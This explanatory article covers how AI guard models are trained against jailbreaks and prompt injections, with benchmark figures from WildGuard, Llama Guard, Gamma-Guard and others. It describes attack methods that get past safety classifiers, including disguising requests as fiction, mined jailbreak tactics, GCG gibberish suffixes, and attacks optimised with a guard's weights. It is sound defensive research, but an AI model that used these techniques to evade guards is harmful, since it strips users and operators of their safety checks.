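# Training AI guard models on adversarial attacks, and how far the robustness goes

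## What is a guard model, and why train one on attacks?

A guard model is a classifier that checks the text entering or leaving a large language model and labels it safe or unsafe. It is separate from the model that answers the user. When the guard flags a text, the service withholds it and usually shows a stock refusal instead. Companies run guards because a chatbot's own safety training can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do what its safety training or filters should prevent. A guard adds another check, and developers can retrain or replace it without changing the chatbot.

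Guards have the same weakness. By 2024, the best-known open guard caught most plainly stated harmful requests but missed a large share of those disguised as fiction or role-play. Developers responded by training guards on disguised requests, and many have since reported large gains. How much those gains help against a new attacker depends on where the training attacks came from and how much the attacker can learn about the guard.

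### Where a guard sits and what it puts out

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, sorts them by when they act. Some guards check the user's prompt before the model processes it. They can block a request before any computation is spent on answering it, but they have to judge from the request alone what the answer might contain. Other guards check the model's response, where any harmful content is visible. By then the model has already done the computation, and a service that displays text as the model writes it may already have shown part of the answer. Developers can run both checks. A few methods instead read the model's internal signals while it generates the response.

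A guard makes the attacker's task harder. Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak of a guarded system as successful only if the guard lets the text through and the model still produces harmful content. Disguising a request heavily enough to get past the guard may garble it too much for the model to give a useful answer.

One of the two common designs is a small encoder, a language model built to read text rather than write it, which turns its input into a score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It labels text benign or malicious and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. The model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so longer texts must be split. It is meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections,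 which are instructions hidden in content a model reads and meant to override what its user or developer asked. Meta built the first version by fine-tuning (further training) an existing encoder, mDeBERTa-v3-base, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The other design is a full language model that writes its label. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on roughly three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model is about eighty times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2. Its input contains a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. Its output is the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line listing the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token,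 so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" in first position as a score and set a threshold for this design too. The same weights (the trained parameters) handle both prompts and responses, and only the instruction changes. A developer can also rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a later guard with a middle label, "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe. The two modes are in effect two settings of one threshold. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on six collections of prompts. The guard caught about 95% of the harmful prompts in strict mode and 78% in loose mode. But strict mode also blocked more harmless requests, so it labelled 86% of all prompts correctly, compared with 91% in loose mode.

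### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a developer tests a guard on 1,000 prompts and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags: 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 150 of 190, or 79%. Most papers fold precision and recall into one number called F1, their harmonic mean:

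$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 here is 77%. Researchers like it as a single score because it falls sharply when either precision or recall is low. But it does not show which kind of error a guard makes, and it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If the same guard screened 10,000 prompts for a service where one prompt in a hundred is harmful, it would flag 75 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones, and its F1 would drop to 22%. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts in WildGuardTest, a much-used benchmark. That is presumably a far higher share of harmful prompts than most public services see.

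Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which at least one attack succeeds within the budget. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 harmful goals and the guard flags 455 of the 500 prompts, its recall is 91%. But if the 45 missed prompts are spread over 30 goals, the ASR is 60%. An attacker needs only one success per goal, so even with a modest miss rate, each retry makes success more likely.

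Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues reserve ASR for cases where the guarded system produces harmful output, and use a separate "pass guardrail rate" for prompts that merely get past the guard. Lin and colleagues use ASR for the share of 282 ready-made jailbreak prompts that their guard failed to flag. Because they allowed no retries, readers can infer little from a 2% ASR under this definition about whether an attacker who can try a hundred times would succeed.

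### The gap that prompted adversarial training

A vanilla prompt states its request directly. An adversarial prompt is a request rewritten so that a classifier is likely to misjudge it, for example by wrapping it in a story or giving the chatbot a character to play. An adversarial prompt can still be harmless, as when a novelist asks for an alarming scene for a book. A test needs harmless adversarial prompts because a guard could otherwise score well by flagging anything that looks odd.

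*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless prompts in both vanilla and adversarial (disguised) forms. Three annotators labeled each item. Llama Guard 2, then Meta's newest guard, scored an F1 of 85.6 on the vanilla prompts and 46.1 on the adversarial ones. The first Llama Guard went from 70.5 to 32.6. The disguised prompts were still readable, since GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to classify the same prompts, dropped only from 93.4 to 81.6. One other open guard, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, lost less than eight points.

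Rao and colleagues concede that a guard built around a different list of harms may lose points on their test simply because its definition of harmful differs from theirs. That could lower a guard's scores on both the vanilla and adversarial halves of the test, but it explains little of the difference between them, because the researchers made the adversarial prompts by rewriting vanilla ones from the same risk categories.

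The same paper shows how this gap matters in use. The researchers sent 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts, one attempt each, to a chatbot called Tulu 2, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that the chatbot had complied. The attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time with no guard model, and still succeeded 53.1% of the time when Llama Guard 2 checked both prompts and responses.

An F1 of 46.1 doesn't show whether the guard missed harmful prompts or flagged harmless ones. Lin and colleagues report recall and precision separately for its successor, Llama Guard 3, which they ran in a compressed form. Recall fell from 78.7% on vanilla prompts to 51.3% on adversarial ones, so the guard missed nearly half of the disguised harmful requests. Precision fell less, from 96.4% to 84.5%.

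These results are now mostly of historical interest. Llama Guard 2 had scored 70.9 over all the prompts in WildGuardTest. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 88.9 for both the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode and WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues had trained on disguised prompts made the same way as those in the test. Meta's later Llama Guard 4 scored only 73.0. However, attackers can write prompts that are not in a benchmark's fixed list.

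### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a guard's parameters, written θ, so that the average loss over the training examples is small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the guard's output for a text x strays from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

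For each text x, A(x) is the set of allowed rewrites. The inner part of the formula searches that set for the rewrite x′ on which the guard does worst, as an attacker would. The outer part adjusts θ to make the loss on x′ small. If the loss is small on the worst rewrite, it is small on every rewrite in A(x), and no allowed attack on that text works.

Formulas of this type go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this one the standard way to think about image classifiers, which can fail completely when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. For an image x, A(x) is every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount, such as 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A picture of a cat altered that little still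 shows a cat, so its label stays correct. Because pixel values are continuous, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each one to raise the loss. The researchers' attack takes a step in that direction, brings the picture back within the allowed range if the step went too far, and repeats. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, a good sign that the search was getting close to the true worst case.

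Even under these conditions the results were mixed. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of untouched pictures, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% of attacked ones. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a quick attack that takes a single large step, the network learned to classify pictures altered by that attack but showed no resistance to the slower one.

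For text, A(x) is every rewrite that keeps the intent of the original. This condition keeps the label y correct, as the limit on distance does for pictures. If a rewrite of a harmful request loses the harmful intent but is still labelled unsafe, the guard learns that harmless text is unsafe. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition as a function that returns 1 when a rewrite preserves the intent and 0 when it does not. A person or a program has to make that judgement for each rewrite, and there is no exact measure of intent to base it on.

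No one can list every input an attacker might try. In *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacking and defending language models has stalled, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the space of possible inputs is practically infinite. It is also discrete, so a word can't be changed by a small amount. They describe automated search over text as close to random search, and note that the best attacks often come from human experts. Qi and colleagues calculate that their attacker, which knows 200 rewriting strategies and can apply up to three in a row, can choose among roughly eight million sequences for a single prompt. Strategies it doesn't know would add to that number.

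The guarantee in the formula therefore does not carry over to text. A developer can lower the loss on the worst rewrite found so far, but the loss on the worst rewrite in A(x) may be higher by any amount.

### A fixed set of attacks or a moving one

Since nobody can compute the inner maximum, developers approximate it, and they do so in two main ways.

Adversarial augmentation means adding a fixed set of adversarial prompts to the training data. The developer collects or generates them once, labels them, and trains as usual. In the formula, this replaces the maximum with an average over a finite list that does not depend on θ. The method needs little extra compute, and people can check the labels by hand. However, the examples become less useful during training. A prompt that fooled an earlier guard, or that just looked tricky to its writer, stops being informative once the new guard classifies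 it correctly, and the method includes no search for the errors that remain.

In-loop adversarial training generates new attacks against the current guard during training and trains the guard on them. Qi and colleagues' system takes each prompt, harmful or harmless, and disguises it up to a set number of times, stopping at the first version the guard gets wrong. If the guard gets every version right, the system keeps the last one. The guard then trains on both the disguised prompt and the original, and the process repeats against the updated guard. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web-browsing AI agents that is trained in a similar way, with an inner loop that collects prompt injections the guard has missed and an outer loop that retrains it on them. In-loop training is closer to the formula because it searches for new bad cases as θ changes. It also takes far more computation, since each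 training example may need many rewrites and calls to the guard.

In practice, many approaches fall in between. A team can finish a guard, collect the attacks that got through, retrain and repeat, which amounts to running the same loop more slowly.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke several defences trained on ready-made attacks. They argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. The evidence that this training works comes from image classifiers. For text, an in-loop attacker searches only the part of A(x) that its methods can reach, so a guard may become very good at stopping the attacks one program tends to produce but remain vulnerable to a person who tries a different approach.

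### What the attacker can see

Any claim of robustness also assumes a level of attacker access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels, which for a guard model mean that the attacker can see its weights, its scores, or only its verdicts.

An attacker who has the guard's weights can run it privately, as often as computing power allows, and calculate which changes to a prompt would lower the score the guard gives it. An attacker who sees only the scores cannot do that calculation, but can still see that a blocked attempt came closer if it scored 0.7 and the previous one scored 0.9. An attacker who sees only whether each prompt was blocked cannot tell how close a failed attempt came. Ordinary chatbot users may know even less, because they often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the guard or from the model behind it.

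Many guards already face the first kind of attacker. Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard and Llama Prompt Guard 2, so a company that deploys either one unchanged gives every attacker full access to it. Retraining on private data hides the final weights, but attacks developed on the public version may still work. Mądry and colleagues measured this effect for images. Their CIFAR10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step attack computed from its own weights, and 64.2% when the attack was computed from a separately trained copy. Hiding the weights therefore preserved about 14 points of accuracy. It also forces the attacker to test on the live service, where the operator can count the attempts and close the account.

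## How are adversarial training examples made, and what do they add?

To train a guard on disguised prompts, a developer needs many correctly labeled examples. Few developers fully explain where theirs came from. WildGuard, the 2024 guard that scored 88.9 on WildGuardTest, is an exception. Rao and colleagues released its training data and the model, retrained the guard with parts of the data removed, and tested it in front of a chatbot. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much the disguised prompts contributed.

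### Building WildGuard's training set

The training set has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts paired with a chatbot's response. WildGuard is trained on them to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response refuses the request. Rao and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an open language model, and found that other starting models gave similar results.

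The items come from four sources. The first is a set of vanilla prompts that GPT-4 wrote. The harmful ones cover 13 kinds of risk, such as fraud or exposing private information, and the researchers split each kind into narrow topics to get more varied requests. The harmless ones either touch on sensitive subjects or merely sound dangerous, like a question about how to smash a tennis ball. The second is a set of adversarial prompts that a program called WildTeaming made by rewriting the vanilla ones. The other two sources are much smaller, with 1,888 prompts from logs of real conversations and 9,491 that people wrote for earlier safety datasets.

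WildTeaming rewrites each undisguised prompt using two to seven jailbreak tactics, which are reusable ways of disguising a request, such as presenting it as part of a novel. It draws the tactics at random from a pool mined from real users' chats. Different combinations of tactics can turn one request into many prompts that look quite different.

The program disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The published counts total 15,778 harmful adversarial prompts and 15,750 harmless ones. Many of these appear twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer, so adversarial prompts make up about 47% of all items.

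With an even split, the guard can't succeed in training by flagging the disguise, so it has to learn to recognise the request underneath. Harmless disguised prompts serve the same purpose in a test. The mix of labels also shifts the guard's threshold for flagging text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an early experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples led the guard to pass some borderline texts it had previously flagged.

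### Keeping the label through a rewrite

Rewriting labelled prompts produces more labelled data with little extra labelling work, because each new prompt can inherit the label of the original. The inherited label is correct only if the rewrite preserves the intent, and a rewrite can make a harmful prompt harmless or a harmless one harmful.

When a program rewrites a prompt but keeps the original label, the label can become wrong. For example, the program might turn a request for help forging a signature into a harmless story about a forger's regrets. If the story is still labeled "harmful", the guard learns to block stories about forgers, which raises its false positive rate. The program might also start with a harmless question about how banks check signatures and add a character who wants to get a forgery past them. If the resulting harmful request is still labeled "harmless", the guard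 learns to let similar prompts through, which lowers its unsafe recall.

One precaution is to constrain the rewriting. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM built its open guard model of the same name. The researchers told the rewriting model that each rewrite must ask for exactly the same harmful information as the original, and that any other rewrite was invalid. Language models do not always follow instructions, so someone still has to check the results.

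Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label their synthetic data and reclassified the items whose labels did not match the intended ones. They then had people label a sample of 500 items. The annotators' majority label matched GPT-4's on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusals. If the sample is typical, about one prompt in twelve has a prompt-harm label that most annotators would reject. The share is probably higher among disguised prompts, since the 92% average includes vanilla prompts.

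More careful checking would not remove all of this disagreement. Three people labelled each prompt in WildGuardTest, and their agreement on whether prompts were harmful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels on the prompts from real conversations, which make up only 2% of the data, are less reliable. They came from OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter that scored an F1 of only 12.1 on WildGuardTest, and the researchers did not audit them.

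Whether a rewrite keeps its label also depends on the guard's policy. WildGuard labels a harmless request as harmless even when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. Qwen3Guard has a separate "jailbreak" category for prompts that explicitly try to override a model's instructions, so the wrapping itself can be a violation. Padhi and colleagues also treat adversarial intent as a separate risk. Their annotators found it hard to judge, with agreement of 0.73 on whether a prompt was a jailbreak and at least 0.82 on every other category. A developer who merges datasets built under different policies may therefore give the guard opposite labels for the same sort of prompt.

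### Removing the adversarial examples

To find out what each source contributed, Rao and colleagues left out one at a time and retrained the guard. These are its F1 scores for classifying prompts:

| Training data | WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | WildGuardTest, all prompts | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
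| Without synthetic vanilla prompts | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Without real conversations | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Without prompts from earlier datasets | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Removing the synthetic adversarial prompts lowered the score on adversarial test prompts by 8.4 points, while removing any other source lowered it by at most one point. The drop is unlikely to be due only to having less data, because removing the vanilla prompts took out more than 31,000 items and did not lower that score.

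The average score on the five other benchmarks was also 1.5 points higher with the adversarial examples than without them. In the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. One possible reason for the difference is that WildGuard trains on a fixed set of plausible prompts rather than on worst-case inputs.

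Still, 8.4 points is a fairly modest contribution. Even without the synthetic adversarial prompts, the guard scored 77.1, higher than every other open guard in the comparison. The best of those, the stricter Aegis-Guard, scored 74.5, and Llama Guard 2 scored 46.1. The synthetic prompts therefore explain only about 8 of the 39 points between Llama Guard 2 and the full WildGuard. One reason for the other 31 is that WildGuard learned the same definition of harm that the test uses. Another is that the older datasets contain some attacks written by people.

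The researchers give only F1 scores for the ablation, so the gain could lie in recall, in precision or in both.

### WildGuard in front of a chatbot

In the filter test on Tulu 2 described earlier, WildGuard cut the attacks' success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%, or 48 requests. Rao and colleagues also sent 250 disguised but harmless prompts to measure the cost:

| Guard in front of Tulu 2 | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
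|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

WildGuard did better than the others at both stopping attacks and avoiding refusals of harmless prompts. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, stopped most attacks but caused refusals on 40 of the 250 harmless prompts, while WildGuard caused one. With so few prompts, however, WildGuard's measured refusal rate of 0.4% is compatible with a true rate of 1% or even 2%.

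The bigger limitation is that WildTeaming generated both the test prompts and many of the training prompts. The 2,250 test prompts come from its WildJailbreak collection. WildGuard was not trained on them, but it was trained on tens of thousands made in the same way. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapts, because no one rewrote the prompts that failed. The 2.4% therefore measures how well WildGuard handles new examples of a familiar kind of attack.

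Another result from the same experiment fits this reading. The researchers trained a version of the chatbot, Tulu 2, on WildJailbreak's training prompts, and without a guard it complied with only 2.3% of the harmful test requests. It seems that either the guard or the chatbot can learn to resist this program's output after seeing enough of it. Adding WildGuard to the retrained chatbot lowered the success rate to 0.7%, so the guard caught many of the prompts that the chatbot missed, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 1.7%.

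### Training on noise

Some attacks leave the harmful request in plain view and add text that disrupts the model. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that uses a language model's weights to search for a suffix, usually a string of gibberish, that makes the model comply. Preserving the label is easy, because gibberish after a harmful request doesn't change what the request asks for. But the search is slow. In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) needed an average of 61 to 102 seconds per suffix, depending on the model under attack.

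Adversarial Prompt Shield, a small encoder with 66 million parameters, was trained on two quick substitutes for suffixes from a full attack search. One is a suffix of twenty randomly chosen strings, which takes less than a tenth of a second to make. The other, a pseudo-attack suffix, comes from a single round of a search that can run for 500 rounds, and takes about two seconds.

Random noise alone was enough to worsen the performance of a classifier trained without it. Across several collections of dialogues, the classifier's average F1 fell from 73.9 on the original texts to 60.4 when the researchers added random suffixes. A version trained with random suffixes scored 73.5 on the original texts and 73.4 on those with suffixes, although the test noise was of exactly the kind it had trained on.

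The tests with real GCG suffixes are more informative, because neither version had been trained on any. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the prompt got past the classifier and the chatbot then gave a harmful answer. With no classifier, the attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the chatbot Vicuna, 35.6% against Guanaco and 44.9% against Falcon. The version trained on random suffixes cut these rates to at most 1.9%, and the one trained on pseudo-attack suffixes cut them to zero. A classifier trained on genuine GCG suffixes also cut them to zero, so for this attack, at least, the pseudo-attack suffixes worked as well as genuine ones, and they took a small fraction of the time to make.

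The attacker in these tests had the chatbot's weights and searched for suffixes that would make the chatbot comply, but did not optimize them to fool the classifier. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions that had also supplied part of the training data, with seven suffixed copies of each prompt. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so a classifier could do well on this test by flagging anything that resembled the list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their noise appears only at the end of a prompt, and suggest adding it elsewhere too.

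### Correcting perturbed embeddings

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also trains on disturbed text but leaves the guard's own weights unchanged. The paper first examines where attacks take effect inside Llama Guard, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes it through 32 layers. Attacked texts had shifted embeddings from the start, but the guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" stayed close to those for the original text until about layer 27, then swung toward the wrong answer.

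The researchers therefore placed a small trainable network, called an adapter, right after the embeddings:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x)$$

Here x is the original embedding, Δ(x) is the correction that the adapter computes, and γ is a learned number that sets the size of the correction. Because γ starts at or near zero, the guard initially behaves as it did before, and training gradually increases the correction. Other small modules adjust the model's attention weights, which set how much each token influences the others. Together, these additions increase the parameter count by less than 0.1% and the running time by about 2%. Both parts were necessary. On one benchmark, correcting only the embeddings gave 58% to 72% accuracy under five attacks, and also correcting attention at every fifth layer raised that to between 94% and 98%.

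According to the paper's summary, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked texts from at most 5% to about 95%, while accuracy on clean texts fell by 8 points. These figures cover twelve published attack methods, of which two append optimised suffixes, seven replace individual words and three rephrase whole sentences. Ten date from 2016 to 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. None is a role-play or persuasion jailbreak of the sort that WildGuard was built to catch.

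The detailed results, with 100 examples per attack on each benchmark, are also less uniform than the summary. Averaged over the twelve attacks, they come to:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, attacked | With Gamma-Guard, attacked | With Gamma-Guard, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 92% |

On AdvBench, the unmodified guard scored well above 5%, and the modified one scored well below 95%. The lowest scores, 73% and 66%, were on two of the sentence-rephrasing attacks. These are the most similar of the twelve to an ordinary jailbreak because they reword the whole request.

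Llama Guard 3 starts with a perfect 100% on clean text partly because of how Lv and colleagues chose their labels. They accepted a label as reliable when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed, which leaves out any text that Llama Guard 3 gets wrong. The 8-point loss is therefore on texts the guard used to classify correctly, and the researchers do not say how many of the new errors are false alarms.

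The adapters produced this large change after training on only 600 examples, half of them attacked. But those examples came from the same three benchmarks and attack families as the test. Lv and colleagues also do not say whether they reran the attacks on the modified guard or reused texts that had fooled the original. This matters because an attacker with the adapters' weights could search for changes that the adapters fail to correct.

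### What developers of current guards disclose

A high score on disguised prompts is more informative if readers know which disguises the guard was trained on. Most developers disclose only part of that information.

In one of the more detailed papers, published by IBM in 2024, Padhi and colleagues collected 24 rewriting strategies and applied them to harmful requests, either singly or three at a time. They also ran two automated attack programs, GCG and TAP, against open chatbots and kept the resulting prompts, so part of the data consists of attacks built to work on a real model. For contrast, they generated harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They describe adding jailbreak disguises only to harmful requests, so a guard may learn to treat the disguise itself as evidence of harm. They do not say how many jailbreak prompts are in the training set. For the 2026 version, Granite Guardian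 4.1, IBM's *Granite* page lists only human annotations and synthetic data from internal red-teaming, meaning attacks staged by the company itself.

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*, synthetic data makes up about 10% of that guard's training set, and generated jailbreak prompts and images are only part of that 10%. The rest comes mostly from people and may contain further attacks. Even so, generated disguises are much less common here than in WildGuard, where they appear in nearly half the items.

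The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes some of how they were made. The team wrote safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with similar wording, such as questions about making a cake and making a bomb, so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Several Qwen models voted on the labels. The report defines a jailbreak category but does not state how many training prompts are adversarial.

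Meta had not released the training data for the first two Llama Guards when Rao and colleagues compared open guards in 2024. Its newer guards have not improved steadily. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored about three points lower than Llama Guard 3 on the prompts in WildGuardTest.

Several smaller projects are more open, partly because they reuse public data. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on WildGuard's training set, with each unsafe prompt labeled by GPT-4.1 according to which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. The training data in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) includes 50,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, all treated as harmful. Guards like these learn from the same tactics that were used to produce WildGuardTest, so a good score on that benchmark has the same limitation as WildGuard's score.

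Others make their own examples. *JavelinGuard* (2025) combines scripted alterations, model-written attacks and handwritten borderline prompts in a dataset of 120,021 samples, of which 75,250 are safe. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic where possible, so its developers can count misses and false alarms for each topic.

Prompts written by a model may not resemble what people type, a problem that affects all of these datasets. *Fence* (2026) addresses this by having one model generate examples while a second classifies examples as real or generated, which should make the first model's output more realistic. Rao and colleagues had listed the same weakness among WildGuard's limitations. They included prompts from real conversations to reduce it, but had fewer than two thousand.

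## Can jailbreaks collected from real users keep a guard current?

One way to make up for WildGuard's shortage of real prompts is to collect more. People try to jailbreak chatbots every day, and their attempts end up in chat logs, on forums and in the traffic of companies that run guards. Guards trained on this material do better on real traffic. But a developer has to find the attacks among millions of harmless messages, usually with the help of another classifier, which also misses some attacks.

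### From chat logs to tactics

The tactics behind WildGuard's synthetic prompts came from real users who had not been asked to attack a model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers mined the tactics from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

The researchers started with single-turn conversations (one prompt and one reply) in which OpenAI's Moderation API had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They accepted a flag on either because the API sometimes misses subtly worded requests. Many of the flagged prompts were undisguised requests. To remove these, the researchers sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a chatbot with light safety training, and kept it only if Llama Guard judged the chatbot's answer harmful. The chatbot would refuse most undisguised requests, so a prompt that got a harmful answer probably contained a trick. This left 16,854 prompts,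 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

Next, the researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. They gave GPT-4 the list and had it state each prompt's underlying request in plain words and identify every tactic used, whether listed or new. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, about six per prompt. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped those with similar definitions, which left 5,688 clusters.

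Once a jailbreak tactic is separated from its original request, it can disguise any other request. WildTeaming rewrites a harmful request using a random selection of tactics, then uses two filters to discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

Real users' prompts were also more elaborate than those from other sources. They averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with 4.6 for PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model keeps revising its attempts, and 1.8 for HH-RLHF, a public set of safety training data. The researchers tested PAIR and the tactics mined from users' prompts on GPT-4, seeing only its replies and making 30 attempts per harmful request. A classifier judged whether GPT-4 had supplied the harmful content. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks that worked. The average of these five rates was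 60.1% for the mined tactics and 44.9% for PAIR.

### What real prompts add

WildGuard was trained on these recombined tactics and a small number of actual prompts from the same logs. When Rao and colleagues removed the actual prompts and retrained the guard, its F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts from real conversations, but by less than one point on the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest. Across five outside benchmarks, including ToxicChat, F1 fell by an average of 2.2 points, or 11 points in total, so the other four lost only about one point combined.

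This suggests real prompts mainly teach a guard what ordinary traffic looks like. The synthetic prompts already contained users' tactics, but they probably lacked the typing errors, pasted text and odd phrasing of real messages. WildGuardTest can't reveal that weakness because its adversarial prompts are also synthetic.

The real prompts helped despite their unreliable labels from the Moderation API, which scores an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat. Perhaps most of the labels were still correct, since a filter can miss many harmful prompts and still be right about most of what it flags and most of what it passes.

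OpenAI saw a similar effect when building an earlier content filter. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, trained one version on about 90,000 public examples, a second with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and a third with another 60,000 from OpenAI's own traffic. They tested all three on real traffic, using a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. For hateful content, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.55 with the synthetic examples and to 0.84 with the real ones. For self-harm, it rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.62.

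### Forums and games

Some people publish their jailbreaks. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a collection called JailbreakHub, with 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' tags. In the collection, 803 accounts had posted at least one jailbreak. Most posted only one, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

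A collector can easily end up monitoring the wrong sources, because the main ones change. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites.

Games are another source of jailbreaks from real users. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a public game from the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, with harder defences at each level. More than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023, and the researchers released 279,675 prompts from about five weeks in late 2024. Human labellers aren't needed to decide whether an attack worked, because the player either gets the password or doesn't. Unlike a list of finished jailbreaks, the game data also shows how people change their approach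 after a refusal.

The drawback is that the task is narrow. Asking for a password isn't harmful in itself, so these prompts are better for training a detector of manipulation than a guard that judges harm.

### Searching live traffic

A company can look for attacks in its own traffic, but they are rare. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, only 3.4% of the texts broke any of their rules, and 0.03% contained threatening hate.

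They therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label. They drew a large random sample, masked personal details and had the model score every text. People then labelled some texts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least sure. In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, roughly 40% of the selected texts broke a rule. Each category of undesired content turned up 10 to 22 times as often as in a random sample.

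Recent systems automate more of the work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates its guard. Staff gather failures from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. A program also searches live traffic for conversations that are far in meaning from anything in the training data. When at least 30 of them form a cluster, a person reviews it. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples based on it, and the company retrains the guard. Sangfor therefore uses live traffic mostly to decide what the synthetic data should imitate.

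An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Sangfor releases an update automatically only if it scores an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, which the models writing the examples handled poorly.

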